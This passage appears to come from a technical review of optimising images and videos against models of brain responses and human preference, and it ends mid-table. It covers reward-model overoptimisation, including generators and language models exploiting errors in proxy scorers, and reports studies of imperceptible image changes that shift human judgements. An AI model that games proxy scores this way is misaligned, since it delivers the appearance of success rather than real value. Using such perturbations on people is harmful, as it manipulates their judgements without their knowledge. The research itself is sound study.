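The "energy" is the predicted response with its sign reversed, so the search looks for low energy. In both formulas the gradient is with respect to xₜ. The diffusion model pulls the image towards pictures like its training images, and the encoding model pulls it towards a higher predicted response. A larger γ or λ gives the predicted response more weight relative to naturalness.

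Pierzchlewicz and colleagues compared their method with the pixel search for 90 neurons in macaque V4. They used two kinds of encoding model. One borrowed its features from an object-recognition network, and the other learned its features from the V4 recordings. For each kind they trained two separate groups of five models, so that one group could guide the search and another could score the results. The scores are average predicted responses:

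| Model guiding the search | Search method | Score from the same kind of model | Score from the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed features | Pixels | 11.43 | 5.51 |
| Borrowed features | Diffusion | 11.76 | 6.53 |
| Learned features | Pixels | 7.59 | 4.42 |
| Learned features | Diffusion | 10.56 | 5.50 |

When the other kind of model scored the images, the diffusion images scored 19% and 24% higher than the pixel images. This suggests the pixel search had relied more on errors specific to the model guiding it. The restriction also didn't lower scores from the same kind of model as the one guiding the search, and each diffusion image took 46 seconds to make, compared with 219 for a pixel image. But the scores are all model predictions, and the comparison included no recordings of neurons responding to the diffusion images.

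### Choosing prompts from a menu

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search further by changing only the words of a prompt. It designs two-second videos to excite a chosen region of the human brain. Each prompt combines choices from fixed menus, such as the subject, lighting, action and camera movement. NEvo evolves these prompts much as XDREAM evolves codes, but with scores from an encoding model. It tries 400 still images, then animates the best one in 200 different ways.

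This search can't adjust individual pixels, so it can exploit an error in the encoding model only if some combination of menu choices triggers it. But it also can't find a preference that the menus don't cover.

Tang and colleagues also tried BrainDiVE's gradient guidance on video, for the face area and the motion area MT, but it failed. The predicted responses averaged only 24% of those to natural videos, many of the generated videos contained visible artefacts, and none showed what the target region is known to prefer. NEvo did better in every comparison. The failure wasn't reward hacking, because gradient guidance didn't raise even the predicted response. Gradients can work with encoding models of this type, since Bladon and Bent's gradient search raised the predictions of TRIBE v2, which takes its features from V-JEPA 2, the same family of video network that NEvo's encoding model uses.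 Their search produced still images and had no generator, so the difficulty may lie in steering a video generator.

NEvo's gains are only predicted, and Tang and colleagues say brain scans are needed to confirm them. They report that their videos reached, on average, the "top 99.8%" of responses to a large set of natural videos and 95.8% for clips from standard localizers. If these figures are percentiles, some real clips still had higher predicted responses. They found that generating videos at a higher resolution usually raised the predicted response, although the encoding model received every video at the same resolution. Some of the score may therefore depend on how well the generator renders a scene rather than what it contains.

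### How much of the picture comes from the generator

Bladon and Bent avoided generators. They argue that if a search for images that drive the face area produces a face, it may come from the generator's training and not from what the encoding model has learned about the region. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues favour using a diffusion model but acknowledge that restricting the search in this way can hide an encoding model's biases. For example, an encoding model that overrates speckle will look sound if the generator never produces any.

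NEvo's main experiments are especially open to this objection. For each region, Tang and colleagues switched off the menus that didn't match its known preferences, so finding faces for the face area was partly built into the search. A later experiment is more convincing because it used the full menus, at a series of points running forward from V1 along the side of the brain. Along this path, the videos changed from colourful textures to moving bodies, then to people acting together, and finally to face-to-face contact.

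The objection can't explain why the same generator produces different images for different regions. Luo and colleagues used BrainDiVE to make 1,000 images for each group of voxels and kept the 100 with the highest predicted responses. For the two people reported, an image classifier labelled 61% and 68% of the images made for face regions as faces, and 97% and 100% of those made for place regions as places. Among the photographs that had produced the strongest measured responses, the figures were 40% and 45% for faces, and 68% and 79% for places. The generator was the same for both, so the encoding model must have supplied the difference between faces and places.

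The generator has more influence over details. Luo and colleagues found more animal faces among NeuroGen's images for the face area than among BrainDiVE's or the best photographs. A scientist who had only NeuroGen's images might conclude that the area responds especially strongly to animals. But the two methods also used different encoding models, so the generator may not fully explain the difference.

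In *BrainACTIV*, García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two influences by altering an existing photograph and comparing the result with the original. Images altered to excite the word area gained text, as expected, but also tools and food. The area might prefer text on small objects, or the tools and food might come from the method, which pulls its target towards a collection of real photographs. García Cerdas and colleagues warn that this pull can bring in whatever objects most often have a preferred feature, so food might appear because it is often small.

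Another approach is to run two generators and look for what their images share. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically* mapped which parts of each evolved image were most closely linked to a site's firing. Maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when the images came from the same site and almost zero when they came from different sites, so the generators agreed only slightly on where the important features were.

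Searching only real photographs avoids features introduced by a generator, but it can only find images already in the collection. Karantzas and colleagues screened 1.2 million photographs for ones that strongly drive V4 neurons and compared the best with their optimised images.

### Scoring the images with other models

A validation encoder can catch errors specific to the model guiding the search. García Cerdas and colleagues guided their search with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and checked the results with two encoding models that don't use CLIP. Both predicted that responses would rise or fall as intended. BrainDiVE's original test was less protected against such errors because the model that guided the search also chose the best images, and the classifier that labelled them was another CLIP-type network trained on the same collection of captioned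 pictures.

Even encoding models with different features can share errors if they learned from the same brain data. All three models in BrainACTIV learned from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains scans of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. Both encoding models used by Chen and colleagues came from this dataset too. In BrainACTIV, García Cerdas and colleagues set the search's target for each person from the other participants' data, so noise in that person's scans couldn't affect it. This precaution doesn't prevent shared errors on kinds of image that the dataset barely covers.

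A small calculation shows why shared errors matter. Take the earlier example with σr = 1 and σe = 1.5, where the best of 1,000 candidates had a predicted response of 5.8 but an expected real response of 1.8. Now let a second model, with errors of the same size, score that image. If half the variance of the errors is common to both models, the second model's average prediction is

5.8 × (1 + 1.125) / (1 + 2.25) ≈ 3.8

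The second model's prediction of 3.8 is closer than the first model's 5.8, but it is still more than twice the real response of 1.8. The second model would predict 1.8 on average only if its errors were unrelated to the first model's.

The V4 comparison shows how much the choice of validation encoder can matter. Diffusion images designed with the borrowed-feature model scored 11.76 on separately trained models of the same kind, but only 6.53 on models of the other kind. Images designed with that other kind scored 10.56 on models of their own kind, so the gap isn't just a result of those models giving lower scores in general. A validation encoder of the same design as the guiding model would have missed this large disagreement. Without recordings, we can't tell which kind of model predicted the brain's responses more accurately.

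An ensemble averages several models' predictions, so errors that belong to only one of them partly cancel. If the search in the calculation above used the average of five models that shared half their error variance, the winner's expected real response would rise from 1.8 to 2.1. Adding more models could not raise it above about 2.2, because averaging does not remove shared errors. If the five models' errors were unrelated, it would reach 2.7. Looking for disagreement within the ensemble also misses shared errors, since the models agree on them.

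Ensembles can predict responses to natural photographs better than single models. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* credits much of its best model's accuracy to averaging models fitted on different splits of the data. In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte (2025) combined models that read different layers of one network, which raised explained variance by one to three percentage points. Almost all of the gain was in early visual areas, so combining models this way would do little to protect a search aimed at the face area. Combining models also added little in Ren and Bashivan's tests on synthetic images. Each extra model also adds computation to every step of the search.

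### Stopping early

If the real response rises and then falls while the predicted response keeps rising, the best point to stop the search is where the real response peaks. Stopping early limits how far the image can move from its starting point, and so how much error the search can accumulate, but stopping before the peak leaves the real response lower than it could have been.

It is hard to know when to stop the search, because it relies only on predicted responses. Tang and colleagues limited NEvo to 400 and 200 evaluations because predicted responses generally levelled off after that. These limits save computing time but do little to prevent over-optimisation, since the real response could have started to fall long before the prediction levelled off. A validation encoder, which Chen and colleagues used, is a better guide to when to stop. But if it shares an error with the guiding model,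 its score may also keep rising as the real response falls, and the search will stop too late.

### Measuring the responses and refitting the model

The most reliable way to find a model's errors is to show the optimised images and measure the brain's responses. Researchers can then add those responses to the training data, refit the model and search again. The new data correct some of the errors that the first search exploited, but the next search may find others, so researchers may need to repeat the cycle several times.

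No published study seems to report how much refitting a model to images from its own search improves its accuracy or the next images it produces. Ren and Bashivan's refitted V4 models come closest, but the researchers didn't use them to design new images. Those models did so badly on natural pictures that it seems wise to keep the old data in the fit, although a simple weighted sum of features may not predict responses to both kinds of image well.

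*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically* describes part of the cycle. After each evolution, the researchers fitted a model to the recorded responses and optimised new images against it, but they did not report showing these to the neurons. For the same site, the new images from the two generators were more alike than the evolved ones, with average similarity rising from 0.414 to 0.539. But similarity between different sites rose by almost as much, from 0.397 to 0.521, so the new images were hardly more specific to their sites.

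Unusual images can be useful training data even if they don't come from a search. *High-contrast "gaudy" images improve the training of deep neural network models* (2020) reports that training on images with exaggerated contrast produces better models of visual cortex.

The clearest evidence for choosing stimuli in response to earlier results comes from experiments that stimulate neurons with light instead of pictures. In *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (2024), an algorithm used the results so far to choose which neurons to stimulate next. It learned an accurate model of how activity spreads between neurons faster than methods that didn't adapt. In the test on real data, the algorithm chose from trials the researchers had already recorded. It also selected stimuli for how informative they were, not for how strong a response they would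 produce. Likewise, an image on which several good models disagree may be more useful for refitting an encoding model of vision than the image with the highest predicted response.

Measured responses can also help researchers choose between models. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues had recordings of V4 neurons responding to 48 optimised images and seven natural ones. The learned-feature model predicted these responses better than the borrowed-feature model, even though the optimised images had been made using the borrowed-feature model.

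Recording time is the main constraint. Recording from the same neuron for long is hard, and the neuron's preferences may drift between sessions, so researchers need to design new images quickly. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues estimate that the images for an earlier V4 study took about 1.25 years of computing on a single graphics processor, and that their diffusion method would cut this to about 0.25 years. In people, each round of testing requires another brain scan.

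### The response and what it indicates

Even if repeated refitting made the model's prediction p always equal the real response r, the search would only raise r, as closed-loop evolution already does. Bardon and colleagues found that face neurons fired strongly for evolved images that people didn't think looked much like faces. A perfect validation encoder would have predicted that firing and a new recording would have confirmed it, but neither check would have revealed that the firing no longer indicated a face.

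A realistic generator can make this gap harder to notice. Luo and colleagues asked people to compare images made for the face area with images made for another face region. People chose the face area's images as having more photorealistic faces in 52% to 89% of comparisons, depending on whose brain data had guided the search. For the photographs that had most strongly activated the two regions, the range was only 34% to 45%. If v is whether people see a face, the optimised images did well, partly because the generator could already produce convincing faces. If v is whether someone enjoys the picture or finds it worth looking at, realism helps much less.

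## Whether a stronger brain response changes perception or preference

Researchers usually optimise an image for one neuron or for the average over one brain region, but what a person sees or likes depends on many neurons together. As a rough model, suppose that how much a picture looks like a dog depends on a weighted sum of firing rates:

d = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i, and wᵢ is how much that neuron contributes to the impression of a dog. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have a weight of 1/1,000, and a photograph of a dog makes each of them fire 20 extra spikes a second, which raises d by 20. An image that adds 200 spikes a second to one neuron and doesn't affect the others raises d by only 0.2. That neuron may be firing faster than it does for any photograph, but the image looks hardly any more like a dog.

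A neuron may also respond to something simpler than the object it seems to detect. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) looked at how face neurons respond to photographs of objects that happen to look like faces. The neurons' extra response came mostly from separate parts, such as dark holes or round shapes, which didn't need to be arranged like a face. This may be why evolved images could excite face neurons without looking much like faces.

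### The size of a change

To find out how firing relates to perception, researchers alter an ordinary photograph and measure the effect on neurons or on people's judgements. They often calculate the size of the alteration by squaring the change in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that two colour photographs 224 pixels square typically differ by about 130 on this measure.

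| Size of change | Spread evenly over the image (brightness levels out of 255) | Concentrated in one place |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 1.1 | One pixel turned from black to white |
| 10 | 6.6 | About 0.6% of the image replaced |
| 30 | 20 | About 5% of the image replaced |
| 130 | 85 | The whole image replaced by another photograph |

The percentages assume that the new patch differs from the old one as much as two unrelated photographs do. A change of 30 is small compared with 130, but it is enough to replace a square patch nearly a quarter as wide as the picture.

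### Driving monkey neurons with small changes

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, showing each image for 100 milliseconds. They used an encoding model built on an adversarially trained network to design image alterations, up to size 10, meant to change each site's firing as much as possible.

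For each of 17 sites, Guo and colleagues took photographs from the category, out of 1,000, that the site responded to least, and altered them to raise its firing. A change of about size 4 was enough, on average, to match the site's response to the category it responded to most. With changes of size 10, the sites fired 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for photographs from their top categories. The altered pictures usually still didn't look like anything from those categories. Guo and colleagues call them superstimuli, but they compared them with the average photograph from the top category, and the best photograph would have drawn a stronger response.

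They also asked 50 people to compare pairs of images, each shown for 100 milliseconds, and say whether the two were identical. With changes of size 1, people were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, even though these changes affected the neurons' firing. People might still notice the changes of size 10 that produced the strongest responses.

Evidence on refitting a model to images from its own search is generally lacking, but this experiment also provides some. After each day's recording, Guo and colleagues refitted the model to the responses to original and altered photographs, then designed new alterations for the next day. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of a size 1 change on firing grew by a factor of 2.7. Some of this improvement may have come simply from having more data, since the number of recorded responses grew from 20,000 to 100,000.

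In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the firing of chosen sites in three monkeys without affecting the other sites they were recording. They fitted a model to one day's recordings, altered new photographs overnight and showed them the next day, again for 100 milliseconds each. They limited the alteration's predicted effect on the other sites rather than its size.

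In one experiment with 50 photographs, they targeted three sites in turn:

| Site | Responses to the original photographs (spikes per second) | Average response to the altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 |

At two of the three sites, the average altered photograph produced more firing than any of the originals. In other experiments, the researchers targeted patterns of activity across about ten sites. The change in the intended direction averaged 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses, about 2.6 times the size of the unintended change. The model overestimated the effects, though it was fairly good at ranking which patterns would be easiest to produce.

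Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues judged by eye that the alterations were nearly imperceptible. They suggest that many patterns of activity in inferotemporal cortex may correspond to much the same perception. If so, r can rise well above its natural range while v, what the animal sees, stays the same. They didn't measure what the monkeys perceived, so this hasn't yet been tested. They also recorded only about ten sites at a time, in an area with roughly 10 million neurons, so the rest of the area may have responded much as usual.

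### Changing what people see

Alterations can change perception much more when researchers optimise them for a category, such as "dog", instead of a neuron's firing. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs to change how an adversarially trained network classified them. They showed 119 people the altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked which of nine kinds of animal each one showed. With changes of size 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular new animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The effects were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

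A change of size 30 is big enough to add real content to a picture. Guo and colleagues point out that anyone can fool people with a change above about 20 by pasting in another object, without using a model. But Gaziv and colleagues found that simply blending in a photograph of the new animal had no effect at these sizes, so the network must have determined which details to add and where.

The kind of network also matters. Alterations designed with a standard network, one without adversarial training, easily fooled that network but had almost no effect on people. McNeal and Ratan Murty found a similar contrast when they altered photographs to change the predicted responses of human brain regions. The alterations looked like noise when the encoding models were built on standard networks, but models built on adversarially trained networks produced larger, meaningful changes that fitted the region's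 known function. McNeal and Ratan Murty intend to use these images in future experiments with people.

The large effects on people therefore look mostly like ordinary sensitivity to real image content. A person who says "dog" when a picture has been given some of a dog's features isn't making the same kind of error as a standard network whose answer changes because of noise. A designer could still mislead people by adding such features to a picture.

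The same approach can make pictures easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered photographs of animals to strengthen a network's output for the correct category. Sixty-two people viewed the pictures for 17 milliseconds each and chose among 16 kinds of animal. They identified 75% of the original photographs correctly and 84% of those with changes of size 20. Ordinary tools for improving lighting and contrast changed the pictures more but had no significant effect.

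Talbot and colleagues then used enhanced pictures to teach people unfamiliar categories, starting with changes of size 8 and gradually reducing them to zero. They tested everyone on unaltered pictures, with four categories to choose from. Enhancement raised accuracy from 47% to 58% for moth species and from 38% to 45% for skin lesions. Here v was how well people learned to recognise real examples, which the researchers measured directly.

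The picture that scores highest for a category may not be the best one to learn from. When images of harmless moles were changed a lot to strengthen the network's output, the moles all began to look like smooth, uniform blobs, which made them easier to tell from melanomas but hid how much real moles vary. Talbot and colleagues also warn that most of the lesions in their data were on pale skin, so the changed images could teach people to expect melanomas to look as they do on pale skin.

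### When the network and people disagree

Experiments that succeed in changing people's judgements don't show that the network categorises pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the codes of the image generator BigGAN for pictures that pairs of adversarially trained classifiers labelled differently, each with high confidence. For example, one classifier labelled a picture a lion and the other labelled it a race car. The researchers kept 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, with ten people judging each picture.

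People largely agreed with one another. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 85% to 87% of the time, while each of the four classifiers predicted it only 49% to 51% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because two of them disagreed about each picture and exactly one matched any given answer. But if one of them had categorised pictures as people do, it would have matched people's answers in most of its disagreements, and none of the four did better than the others.

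Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 adversarially trained classifiers that they hadn't used in the search. These agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. A classifier can therefore predict people's judgements fairly well and still be wrong about half the time on pictures that a search chose to make it disagree with another classifier.

### Very small changes

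Smaller changes to an image better test whether people share a network's more surprising sensitivities. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) limited the change in any pixel value to a set number of brightness levels out of 255. A limit of 2 levels corresponds to a size of at most 3 on the table's scale, 16 levels to at most 24, and 32 levels to at most 49.

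In one experiment, 38 people viewed each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short visual processing. They then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Changing pixel values by up to 32 levels towards the wrong label raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with applying the same changes upside down. The changes may have partly hidden the original object, so the higher error rate doesn't prove that people saw the object named by the wrong label.

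Later experiments dealt with this problem by showing people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. For example, one version of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people had to say which looked more like a cat. About 390 people took part in each experiment. With changes of just 2 levels, they chose the version altered towards the named category 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the alterations chose it 85% of the time. When people had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 levels.

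Very small changes can affect which of two otherwise identical pictures people choose, but they rarely change what people think a picture shows. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks detect. Some of these patterns involve edges. People preferred alterations made with a type of network that relies more on shape, and these alterations contained more edges.

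Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) are more sceptical of such agreement between people and networks in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They argue that people in earlier experiments often made educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. This is a serious objection to experiments in which people see strange synthetic images and choose from a few labels. It applies less to the omelette experiment, in which people chose different versions from the same pair depending on whether they were asked about a cat or a truck.

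Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a small bias could matter if someone applied it automatically to pictures seen by millions of people. They raise the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to look more trustworthy, but didn't test this. A two-point shift in a forced choice between nearly identical pictures is weak evidence of how much judgements of trust would change when people see only one picture.

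### Responding and liking

A stronger brain response may not mean that people like an image more. *Less is more* (2025) reports that people tended to like images less when their visual systems used more energy to process them. It proposes that pleasure is a quick signal that steers people towards things that take little energy to process. A search for images that drive up activity throughout the visual system could therefore produce pictures that people like less.

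*Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (2024) argues that complexity can increase people's liking for art, so the relationship isn't so simple for every kind of image. Total energy use is also different from the firing of one neuron. The images evolved for monkey neurons were much simpler than photographs, so they might excite one neuron strongly while the rest of the visual system uses little energy.

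### Forecasting which videos people watch

Some brain responses help forecast how people behave. In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) scanned 40 people watching 32 videos from two popular science channels on YouTube, and analysed data from 36 participants. Everyone had to watch the first few seconds of each video and could then skip the rest. The researchers compared the participants' brain activity with how many views each video received per day on YouTube and what share of it the average viewer there watched.

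The study focused on four brain regions that earlier research had linked to choice. Two of them were the nucleus accumbens, whose activity tends to rise when people feel positively excited, and the anterior insula, which is more active during anxiety or general arousal. Videos that produced more activity in the accumbens during the first four seconds tended to get more views per day (a correlation of 0.46). With the other regions taken into account, more activity in the insula was associated with fewer views and less of the video watched.

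The table compares forecasts based on the participants' behaviour, their ratings of how the videos made them feel, and their brain activity. "Explained" is the share of variation between videos that a forecast accounts for, adjusted for the number of measurements it uses. "Error" is the typical error on videos left out of the fit, so lower is better.

| Basis of the forecast | Views per day: explained | Views per day: error | Share watched: explained | Share watched: error |
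|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0% | 0.870 | 35% | 0.097 |
| Ratings | 0% | 0.854 | 0% | 0.122 |
| Brain activity | 28% | 0.790 | 16% | 0.120 |
| All three | 23% | 0.875 | 51% | 0.097 |

Brain activity predicted views per day better than what participants chose or said, although its error on new videos was only 7% to 9% lower. Tong and colleagues conclude that brain activity also added information beyond behaviour about the share watched, because the explained variation rose from 35% to 51%. But the error on new videos stayed at 0.097, so forecasts did not visibly improve.

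The experiment also had a small sample of thirty-two videos, and the researchers chose them to differ widely in how much of each one people watched, which makes differences easier to forecast. They had also collected the YouTube figures before the scans, whereas a proper forecast would predict views that haven't happened yet. Few participants recognised any of the videos, though, and leaving those people out didn't change the results.

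Even a reliable correlation of this kind wouldn't show that making a video to excite the accumbens would get it more views. Tong and colleagues studied ordinary videos that weren't optimised for brain activity. Optimisation could break the link between accumbens activity and views, as it broke the link between how strongly face neurons fire and how much an image resembles a face.

### Predicted activity and YouTube replays

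Scanning people is expensive, so it is tempting to use an encoding model's predictions instead. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether this works with TRIBE v2. In July 2026, they reported results for the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, including music, comedy, talks and science. They reduced the predicted activity at each second to one number:

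eₜ = √((1/V) Σᵥ Pₜᵥ²)

Here Pₜᵥ is the predicted response at time t at point v on the surface of the cortex, and V is the number of points (20,484). Because the formula squares each response, a predicted fall in activity counts as much as a rise of the same size.

Sahu and Pandey compared this number with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows how often viewers return to each part of a video. They removed the smooth trend over time from both series before correlating them, because people often replay the opening whatever it contains, and predicted brain activity also tends to change steadily over a clip.

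The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.15, so it could easily be zero. The loudness of the soundtrack had a similar correlation, 0.040. Results were similar for separate networks of brain regions and for particular areas linked to value and emotion. The data rule out an average correlation above about 0.14, the upper end of a 90% interval, but not a smaller effect. The study also failed a stricter test, set in advance, for showing that any effect was below 0.10.

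Sahu and Pandey also trained a model to predict replays from the full pattern of predicted brain activity. Its output had a correlation of 0.47 with actual replays, but this came from the shape that most replay curves share. A control that ignored the brain predictions and used the average replay curve from other videos did just as well. After a stricter correction for time, the trained model's output matched a video's own replay curve no better than it matched the curves of unrelated videos (0.14 versus 0.15).

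The replay graph shows how often people go back to each part of a video, relative to its most replayed part. People may go back because they loved a moment, missed a word, wanted to repeat a step in a recipe or followed a chapter marker. The graph doesn't show whether viewers enjoyed the video, shared it or kept watching. A gripping scene that everyone watches once, for example, may produce few replays.

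The graph is also coarse for long videos, because YouTube divides every video into 100 parts whatever its length. For 29% of the videos, the first minute contained fewer than ten of these parts. Sahu and Pandey estimate that the graph is reliable enough for a perfect predictor to reach a correlation of about 0.9. But they got this figure by comparing alternate points on the same curve, which would agree closely on any smooth curve, so it doesn't show that replays measure engagement well.

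The result doesn't contradict the findings of Tong and colleagues, who measured brain activity and compared whole videos, whereas Sahu and Pandey used predicted activity and mainly compared moments within a video. The version of TRIBE v2 they used also covers only the surface of the cortex, so it makes no prediction for the nucleus accumbens, the region that best forecast views per day.

Sahu and Pandey made one comparison between whole videos, which is closer to the earlier study. A video's average predicted activity had a correlation of −0.09 with its number of views, which is not significantly different from zero. But all 48 videos were popular, with at least 80,000 views each, so this was a weak test of whether predicted activity differs between successful and unsuccessful videos.

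Nobody scanned people watching these 48 videos, so we don't know where the link failed. The model may have mispredicted how brain activity changes from moment to moment (a gap between p and r), or it may have predicted the activity correctly but the activity had little to do with replays (a gap between r and v). Sahu and Pandey favour the first explanation, suggesting that a model trained to predict the average person's response averages out the details that matter. Their evidence is a faint signal in the visual features that TRIBE v2 takes as input, which disappeared from its predictions, but they describe it as borderline.

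Public tools already use TRIBE v2 to score videos for "virality", though their existence doesn't show that they work. One is *TRIBE Virality*, by a developer called prakhar-bhartiya, who describes its score as a heuristic and not a scientific measurement.

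## Image generators optimised against models of human preference

Developers can aim for pictures that people will like without measuring brain activity. They can show people two pictures made from the same prompt, record which one each person chooses, and fit a reward model that predicts the choices. They then optimise an image generator against the reward model's score. As before, p is the score and r is people's actual choice. Here, v might be whether the picture contains what the person asked for.

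### Fitting a score to people's choices

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two images made for the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(A) − s(B)]))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes, it minimises a loss over pairs of preferred and rejected images, which for each vote is

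loss = −log P(chosen image beats rejected image)

The loss is 0.13 if the model gave 88% to the image that the person chose, and 2.13 if it gave 88% to the other image. Confident mistakes therefore increase the loss the most.

The loss depends only on differences in score between images made for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt wouldn't change the loss, so the votes don't determine whether a given score means the same for a portrait as for a street map.

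In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of human preference to about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. The votes came from Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two images without knowing which generators made them. They started with Qwen3.6-27B, a network that takes both images and text, and added a layer that outputs a single score. They slightly altered the colours of the training images and added faint noise so that the score would depend less on such details. PickScore and HPS, two older public reward models, are versions of CLIP retrained on human choices.

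Reward models differ a lot in accuracy. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested four of them on two collections of human choices, where guessing would be right half the time. CLIP, which learned from captions instead of preferences, predicted 60% of the choices. HPS predicted 73%, and two newer models called ICT and HP each predicted about 88%.

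### Three ways to raise the score

If the reward model is differentiable, a computer can work backwards from the score, through the picture and the diffusion steps that produced it, and calculate what change to each of the generator's weights would raise the score. Working through every step takes a lot of memory, so Ba and colleagues used only the last two. Neuroscientists run the same kind of gradient search against encoding models, but they change a single image rather than the generator. If the generator learns to exploit an error in the reward model, this can affect its pictures for every prompt.

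Reinforcement learning needs only the scores. The generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, and training makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. A common version, GRPO, weights each picture by its advantage:

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in this formula. Scores of 0.36, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 give the same advantages, although the gaps are ten times smaller and may be just noise in the reward model.

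Developers can also leave the generator unchanged and search for a high-scoring picture when someone asks for one. The simplest method, best-of-n, makes n pictures and keeps the one with the highest score. Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried this with the generator SDXL in *Spectral Evolution Search*. Keeping the best of 200 pictures raised the average aesthetic score, a prediction of how attractive people find an image, from 5.22 to 6.35. An evolutionary search using the same number of evaluations reached 6.55. Both searches were maximising this score, so the figures don't show how much better the pictures looked.

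### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues used language models to measure how the real value changes as optimisation goes on. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The researchers labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

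They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original:

KL = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the optimised and original models give to an output y, and the average is over the optimised model's outputs. KL is zero if nothing has changed. Writing d for √KL, they found that these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

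Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α mostly reflects the early gain, and β sets how strongly the later losses build up. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. On these curves, the whole gain disappears at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

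Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold scores started to fall later. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning reached a similar gain to best-of-n at a much higher KL, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

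Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, since the simple selection effect described earlier can't cause a fall by itself.

A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), studied methods that train a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, so overoptimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. Such training tends to encourage long answers, but penalising length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

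No people rated the outputs in the 2022 experiment, and the gold model resembled the proxies, so the curves describe the gap between two models' scores. Gao and colleagues note that they left out any mismatch between what people choose and what people want, which is the gap between r and v. Most of the image experiments below track training steps or scores instead of KL, so they can't show whether the same equations hold for images.

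### Aesthetic scores rise while other measures fall

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its aesthetic score from 5.5 to about 6.0, using six existing methods and one of their own. They then calculated measures that the training hadn't targeted. The table shows two of the existing methods, DDPO and TDPO, and the new one. Higher is better in every row.

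| Measure | Original generator | DDPO | TDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
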